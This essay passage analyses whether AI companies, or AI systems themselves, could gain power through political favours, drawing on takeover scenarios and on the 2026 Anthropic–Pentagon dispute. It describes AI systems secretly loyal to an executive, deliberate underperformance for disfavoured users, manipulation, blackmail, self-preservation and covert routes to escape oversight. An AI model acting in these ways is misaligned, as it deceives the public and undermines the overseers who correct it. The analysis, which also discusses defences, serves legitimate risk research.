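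Trump called for a single federal standard in July 2025. Brockman and his wife gave $25 million to his main super PAC in September, and the executive order followed three months later. The order looks like a returned favour, although Trump had taken his position before the donation. He may have been repaying Andreessen and Horowitz, who had supported him in 2024, but he also saw AI as central to the economy and to competition with China. The timing alone doesn't show whether he was repaying donors or already agreed with them.

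The votes in Congress are no more conclusive. In the House, every Democrat who voted opposed the 2025 budget bill, and nearly every Republican supported it. Ritchie Torres, the Democrat whom pro-AI groups later helped most, voted the opposite way from the Republicans they helped. But the bill was mainly about taxes and health care, so AI is unlikely to have decided many members' votes.

The Senate voted on the ban separately, but even Cruz voted to remove it once he knew he had lost. Gallego and Slotkin also voted to remove it, although Andreessen and Horowitz's firm wanted the ban and had helped fund Fairshake's support for the two senators. If they felt they owed the firm a favour, that did not extend from cryptocurrency to AI. These votes also came before Leading the Future existed, so they cannot show whether the politicians it supports return the favour.

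New members elected in November 2026 take their seats in January 2027. If Gober then votes to override state laws, he would probably have done so without American Mission's money. Nathaniel Moran, a Republican congressman from Texas, is a better test. Leading the Future spent $200,000 to support him in the general election even though he had co-sponsored the AI Kill Switch Act. If he stopped supporting the bill, that would be harder to explain by selection, though he was in little danger of losing his seat and may not think he owes Leading the Future much.

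## Political favours in scenarios of AI takeover

Musk gained a few months of unusual power by helping Trump, and the AI super PACs have won much less. Writers on AI takeover imagine far more capable systems, which might help politicians in ways no donor can today. Yet favours play a small part in most of their scenarios, where politicians usually give way because they depend on an AI system, because it deceives them, or because someone uses force.

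### The company head who advises a president

A returned favour may be the turning point in a story from the AI Futures Project, which publishes detailed forecasts of AI development. The main character runs OpenBrain, a fictional American company whose AI is several months ahead of its rivals' in 2027. The company's AI systems are secretly loyal to him.

He loses much of his visible influence when the president puts a committee of officials and company representatives in charge of the AI. But the AI talks the other members out of seeking more power for themselves. It then helps persuade the government to pool all American computing power for advanced AI in one project, supposedly to stay ahead of China, which sidelines his rivals. As the AI spreads through the economy, it advises everyone with political ambitions, but it gives him and his allies better advice and sabotages his opponents at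 important moments. It also tilts social media in his favour.

In one scenario, a politician with close ties to an AI system's operator wins the 2028 US presidential election and makes the operator a special adviser. The operator gradually replaces the president's other advisers with people loyal to himself. Eventually, Chinese diplomats negotiate with him first, and the US and Chinese presidents meet only to shake hands on the result.

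The president may have made the appointment to return a favour, since the AI was already helping his allies, but the author doesn't explain his reasons. The author compares the job to Musk's at the start of Trump's second term. Musk lost his influence when he and Trump fell out, whereas the fictional executive uses the job to surround the president with his own people. The president's gratitude therefore has to last only until the executive has done this, because after that the president depends on him.

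Members of the AI Futures Project estimate a 2 to 20 percent chance that a company head uses AI to become a dictator, assuming AI systems don't take over themselves. Someone who thought AI systems had a 30 percent chance of taking over would multiply these figures by 0.7 to get an overall chance of 1.4 to 14 percent. This range covers every route to dictatorship, including military coups, so the chance of one that involves political favours must be smaller. The range excludes takeovers by small groups, and including them would make the total larger.

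Readers who commented on the story disagreed mainly about how much an AI could achieve without anyone noticing. One thought that subtle manipulation could raise the executive's odds of success tenfold at most, for example from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 100. The same reader doubted that TikTok could ever have put a pro-Chinese candidate in power, and expected the people losing power to realise that something was wrong.

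The author replied that the executive already has power and prestige when the story begins. The author also thought an AI only as good at politics as the best humans might still succeed if it knew what everyone wanted and could coordinate its influence over all of them. The critic later accepted that the manipulation would probably work if the AI were as far beyond human politicians as the story assumes, but still doubted that a weaker AI could do it.

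Another reader saw plenty of research on nudging large groups of people, but no evidence that an AI could get particular individuals to do particular things. Favours are an old way to do that. Helping a president or senator win an election, for example, gives them a reason to agree when asked to appoint an adviser or drop a bill.

### Leaders who need no supporters

Politicians return favours partly because they need other people. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by the research organisation Forethought, argues that advanced AI could remove this need. Even dictators now rely on soldiers, officials and workers, who can refuse to obey. A leader with enough AI systems could replace these people.

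Forethought is especially worried that a few executives or officials could have exclusive access to AI much better than anyone else's at strategy, persuasion and hacking. In one example, a head of state puts all advanced AI development under a new agency and keeps the best systems for himself. His party wins landslides with carefully targeted messages. He prosecutes opponents selectively, blames a foreign power for a cyberattack he ordered, takes emergency powers and finally dissolves the legislature.

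In this example, AI helps the leader win elections, but he owes no one a favour for it because he controls the AI himself. A company that had helped him win office would be in a weak position. He would need its engineers at first, but Forethought expects that a successful coup leader could eventually replace even his closest allies with AI, so the company would have to call in the favour before then.

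*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a process that doesn't require anyone to plot. It argues that governments serve their citizens partly because they need them to pay taxes, staff offices and fight wars. States that live on oil revenue depend less on their citizens and can use the money to keep the loyalty of elites and the army. If AI did most of the work, governments might similarly come to depend on AI companies for revenue. This would be a major change, since workers have received about 60 percent of American national income for more than a century.

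A governor in such an economy might veto the liability bill because one company's data centres paid for her state's schools. She would do so even if the company had never helped her campaign, and so would her successor.

Competition between politicians could also create dependence. Eisenpress (2024), in *Gradual AI Disempowerment*, predicts that parties which use AI well will win elections and the rest will lose, so politicians will have to use it. They would then need AI whether or not they felt grateful for it. But they would not necessarily need any one company's AI, and the persuasion experiments suggest that campaigns could switch suppliers without losing many votes.

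*Extreme power concentration*, published by the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, describes a scenario that combines deception and dependence. A fictional company, Apex AI, gets three of the nine seats on a council that controls American AI development, and supplies the council's security systems and AI advisers. By 2032, AI companies provide most federal tax revenue. When the president proposes to block a merger that would give Apex control of 60 percent of the country's AI computing power, the council's economic models predict that doing so would lead to collapse and a Chinese victory. The president drops the idea. He may owe Apex nothing, but all his information about the merger comes from systems biased towards it.

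### A ruler's bargain with a rogue AI

The scenario most like an exchange of favours involves an AI system that pursues its own goals outside human control. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) suggests that such a system might persuade a dictator to do what it wanted in return for technological or political advantages. It could also use blackmail, or pay people with stolen money. Until robots are common and dexterous, it would depend on people for electricity and hardware.

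This would be instrumental reciprocity, so the ruler wouldn't have to feel grateful. The arrangement probably wouldn't last, though. Bengio and colleagues argue that deals hold while neither side can be sure of winning a conflict, and that an AI determined to preserve itself would probably keep a deal only until it could take over.

The ruler has reason to worry that the AI will stop cooperating once it no longer needs him, just as the company worries that the governor will stop cooperating once she has won. If he understood this risk, he would value the AI's promises of future help less and would not be willing to grant as large a favour in return.

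Bengio and colleagues also point out that an AI system risks exposure whenever it tries to persuade someone. They suggest that it might build up trust first, or nudge a person who is choosing between two options towards the one it prefers. A politician swayed in this way would think she had made up her own mind, so she would feel no debt and have no secret to reveal. An AI that could do this reliably would have little need for favours.

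### How favours could build on one another

80,000 Hours explicitly mentions electoral favours as one possibility in a longer list. It says AI could make an unusually intensive and personal effort to win over each member of Congress, including "offers of money and superhuman AI assistance for their reelection campaigns".

This offer could start a loop. An AI company helps politicians win, and they repay it with lighter rules, permits or contracts. These favours help the company build more capable AI, which makes its help more valuable at the next election. Kulveit and colleagues describe a similar loop without favours, in which companies use economic power to shape policy, which then gives them more economic power.

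To drive the loop, the favours would have to bring something the largest AI companies and their owners can't easily buy, such as an advantage over their rivals. Money alone probably wouldn't be enough, because they can already afford to spend far more on elections than they do. A veto of the liability bill would help rivals too, so an exclusive contract, access to government data or a rule that hindered competitors would do more to make the company irreplaceable. Forethought lists lobbying for restrictions on competitors among the ways a leading AI project could extend its lead.

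The inequality for repayment shows why this matters. Without threats or gratitude, it limits the favour the governor will grant to δp(b − r). Suppose again that b, the value of the company's help, is 10 and δp is 0.6, and that each favour weakens the company's rivals:

| Election | Value of the best alternative, r | Largest favour she will grant |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First | 8 | 1.2 |
| Second | 6 | 2.4 |
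| Third | 3 | 4.2 |
| Fourth | 0 | 6.0 |

The numbers are invented, but they show how a company could start with a small request and end with a large one. The requests stop growing at 6 once the politician has no alternative left, unless the company's help becomes more valuable. If better AI raised the value of that help, b, to 20, the limit would rise to 12.

A far-sighted governor might refuse the first favour because it would weaken her position later. But she will probably have left office by the fourth election, so most of the harm would fall on her successors. One legislator among a hundred has even less reason to protect everyone else's choice of suppliers.

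A company could also make favours easier for politicians to grant. *The Closing Window* (2026) warns that AI companies may use their own systems to persuade the public to support continued AI development, and mentions a company that apparently funded an AI-generated news site to discredit critics. If voters came to dislike the liability bill, the governor would lose fewer votes by vetoing it, so the company would need less leverage over her, or none.

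Each turn of the loop needs its own evidence. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) say in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that, in catastrophic scenarios generally, evidence for one step does not automatically support the whole path.

Researchers could test whether better AI wins more elections by giving the best system to a random half of a group of candidates and a free one to the rest. If vote shares varied by about 10 points for other reasons, the trial would need roughly 1,600 candidates in each half to have a good chance of detecting a gain of one point. The persuasion experiments can't replace such a trial, because they don't measure what a system could add by planning a whole campaign better than any human.

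The best evidence that politicians return AI companies' favours would be a change of position. Researchers could look for politicians who had supported strict rules, received substantial help from an AI company, and then moved further towards its position than similar politicians who got no help. They could also repeat the Colombian close-election comparison with AI companies and their contracts.

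It would be harder to show that a favour made a company's AI better than its rivals', because a company may win a government contract because it is already ahead. Researchers could use the same method to compare companies that barely won a large contract with companies that barely lost one. If the winners' models then improved faster, the contracts would be a likely cause.

Even if the loop worked every time, it could repeat only as often as politicians need re-election. Four elections take eight years for a member of the U.S. House of Representatives and usually sixteen for a governor. 80,000 Hours suggests that AI could progress too quickly for election cycles to have much influence. In that case, the loop might repeat only once or twice before something else decided who held power. If progress is slow, rivals have more time to catch up. The loop is therefore most dangerous if a company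 can stay ahead for many years, or if a single favour, like the government's decision to pool computing power in the OpenBrain story, is enough to put its rivals out of business.

### Whether a politician could owe an AI system

So far, the company or its owner has been the one to collect. An AI system that wanted to collect for itself would be in a much weaker position:

| What a creditor needs | An operator | An AI system acting for itself |
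| --- | --- | --- |
| To be there when the debt falls due | Companies and owners usually survive several elections | Its developer may have replaced it |
| Something to withhold | Money, staff and access to its models | The quality of its work, until someone notices |
| A way to ask for repayment | A lobbyist | A conversation that other people may read, or a human go-between |
| A debtor who knows whom she owes | The governor knows the company's name | The governor could expose it, unless she knows only the go-between |

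Sienicki and Sienicki include persistence among the conditions for an autonomous AI system to threaten humanity, and an AI system would also need to persist to collect on a political favour. If a model that wrote a governor's speeches has been retired by the next election, it can't help her again, so she loses nothing by ignoring it. A newer model could take over its claim to the favour only if it had the same goals and knew about the favour. In the OpenBrain story, each generation of AI passes its goals to the next. Thousands of copies of one model could also claim a favour together if they all had the same goals.

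A model that expected its developer to replace it might not wait for a politician to return a favour. Bengio and colleagues think such a system could decide to act quickly, even if its plan might fail. Political favours would suit it badly, since the governor may have nothing useful to give until a year after the election.

The operator normally decides who can use a model, so the model can't openly cut off a disloyal politician. It could do worse work for her instead. Forethought considers systems that help one person fully while deliberately underperforming for others. But if the model writes her a bad speech, that puts no pressure on her unless she knows why it was bad. Otherwise she will blame the software and switch to another supplier.

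The AI could tell her, but she could report it, and its developer would probably retrain it or shut it down. She might keep quiet if the scandal would ruin her as well, or if the AI had already given her something she wanted to hide. In either case, she would be acting out of fear. Without such leverage, the AI would have to reveal itself before it knew whether she would cooperate.

A human front would solve part of this problem. A consultant could sell the AI's work to the governor as his own and later ask for the veto. She would owe him rather than the AI, and she might repay him more readily, since people seem to feel less obligation towards machines than towards other people. But the AI would have the same trouble with him as parties have with their brokers. He could keep the benefits, ask for the wrong favour, or threaten to reveal the AI unless it did more for him. To control him, the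 AI would have to pay him, blackmail him or remain useful to him.

Operators have none of these problems. A company can legally employ a lobbyist, give her name to the governor's staff, and wait four years. When the company's AI writes a politician's speeches and analyses the voters, the politician is grateful to the company.

For this reason, an AI system might do better to rely on favours that politicians owe its operator. Bengio and colleagues think a rogue AI would want more data centres and less regulation of AI. Many AI companies already lobby for both. A model that helped write its developer's policy proposals could recommend these goals, and the company's lobbyist would then ask the governor for them. Neither the governor nor the lobbyist would have to know that the AI wanted anything.

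Outsiders would find it hard to tell whether an AI was using a company to gain political favours. The OpenBrain story points out that an executive who seizes power with a loyal AI looks the same from the outside as one whom the AI is using and will later betray. An ordinary lobbying campaign would also look the same whether or not the company's AI had influenced it. If the company asked for a policy that made it less money but gave its AI systems more freedom from oversight, that would be some evidence that the AI had influenced the request.

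### Politicians who turn on their patrons

A governor who owes an AI company a favour commands a police force and signs government contracts with the company. National governments can do far more, including investigating a company, blocking its mergers, prosecuting its executives and buying from its competitors.

The American government used some of these powers against Anthropic in 2026. In February, Trump and his defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, accused the company of endangering national security and labelled it a supply chain risk. Anthropic's chief executive refused to back down because he was concerned that its products could be used for mass surveillance or autonomous armed drones. *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (Weinger, 2026) reports that a federal judge in California struck down the label in August. The judge called it "unlawful retaliation", according to *Judge rules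 Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* (Kelley, 2026).

A month later, an appeals court in Washington ruled two to one for the Pentagon in a separate case about a different rule. The Pentagon can therefore keep removing Claude from its systems and barring it from defence work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The majority thought the Pentagon had "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might alter Claude to stop it from doing work the Pentagon considered necessary.

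The dispute shows a danger for any company that hopes to gain leverage by making politicians depend on it, even though no election debt was at issue. Officials removed Anthropic's products partly because they feared what the company could do with its control over those products. The more a company could hurt a government by withholding or changing its AI, the more reason the government has to find another supplier first.

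To use its power against a company, the government also has to be able to manage without it. The Pentagon had contracts with several AI developers, so it could drop one. It had much less choice with SpaceX when Trump and Musk fell out. In the Apex scenario, the president has the legal power to block the merger but no longer has independent advice on the consequences. State power is therefore a good defence early on but weakens as the government comes to rely on a single company.

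Courts can protect the public from a company that buys favours, but they can also protect a company from politicians who have good reasons to act against it. The two Anthropic rulings show how hard it can be to predict which side will win.

Rival companies are another obstacle to the loop, since any of them can offer the governor similar help and ask for less. Forethought considers the risk of a coup much higher if a single project develops the most advanced AI, though still serious with several. It expects the number of leading projects to fall because costs will rise, AI will speed up AI research, and governments may merge projects for security. Competition also protects the public less well on general rules than on contracts, because all the companies might gain if the governor vetoed the liability bill.

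Voters can punish a politician for returning a favour, as many AI-backed candidates feared in 2026. 80,000 Hours notes that voters, civil society and the media will try hard to keep their power if they can tell what is going on. A series of small changes to technical rules is much harder to follow than a single unpopular veto, especially if people get their news and advice from AI systems made by the companies that benefit. Kulveit and colleagues add that formal elections could continue after losing much of their meaning. Politicians might still make the decisions, but rely on AI to tell them which laws to pass, how to write them, and what the existing law is.

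Even someone with AI powerful enough to seize control by force might prefer to use political favours. The executive in the OpenBrain story could probably carry out a military coup, but he doesn't need to. A coup would cause turmoil and resistance, whereas he can gain influence over a president without doing anything that looks illegal. Favours are most useful to someone who is strong enough to be valuable to politicians but too weak to do without them, which describes today's AI companies better than a superhuman AI.

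### What would make the danger greater

Relying on a single AI supplier would remove most of the protections. Politicians would have no other company to turn to, the government could not easily cancel its contracts, and no rival would have an interest in exposing the company. Forethought recommends that governments buy AI for critical systems from several independent providers, and avoid combining AI projects into one unless this is necessary to reduce other risks. It also recommends sharing the most capable strategic systems with legislatures as well as the executive, so that one side can't use them to outmanoeuvre everyone else.

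Hidden help would weaken voters and rivals, because they can't object to help they don't know about. A LessWrong post, *ai company insiders can bias models for election*, estimates that AI misinformation could persuade enough people to change close American elections. It warns that some results, such as lifetime appointments to the Supreme Court, are very hard to reverse. The eight-week field experiment on covert persuasion gives a reason to doubt that this estimate applies to today's assistants. A company that wants to be repaid would benefit most from help that the politician knows about but the public doesn't. Election rules requiring companies to disclose free AI services would make such help harder to arrange.

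AI developers could also train their models to refuse to help with such schemes, but the early steps would look ordinary. Forethought notes that some activities that could lead to a coup differ only in degree from legal ones, such as lobbying. A model asked to write a campaign plan on Monday and a list of the governor's weaknesses on Thursday might have no reason to refuse either request. Forethought therefore suggests that companies keep records of how people use their most capable systems and review them for patterns over many sessions. Someone outside the company would also have to see the records, since its executives might be the ones seeking power.

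A ruler who can't lose an election has less need of help winning votes, so an AI company can't earn much gratitude that way. But he has little to fear from voters when he returns a favour, and he may want other kinds of help, such as surveillance of his opponents. Bengio and colleagues think AI systems could gain influence most easily where power is heavily concentrated, because persuading the leader can be enough. In a democracy, an AI company that wanted to change a law might need a governor, two legislative chambers and several judges to agree, and most of them wouldn't owe it a favour.
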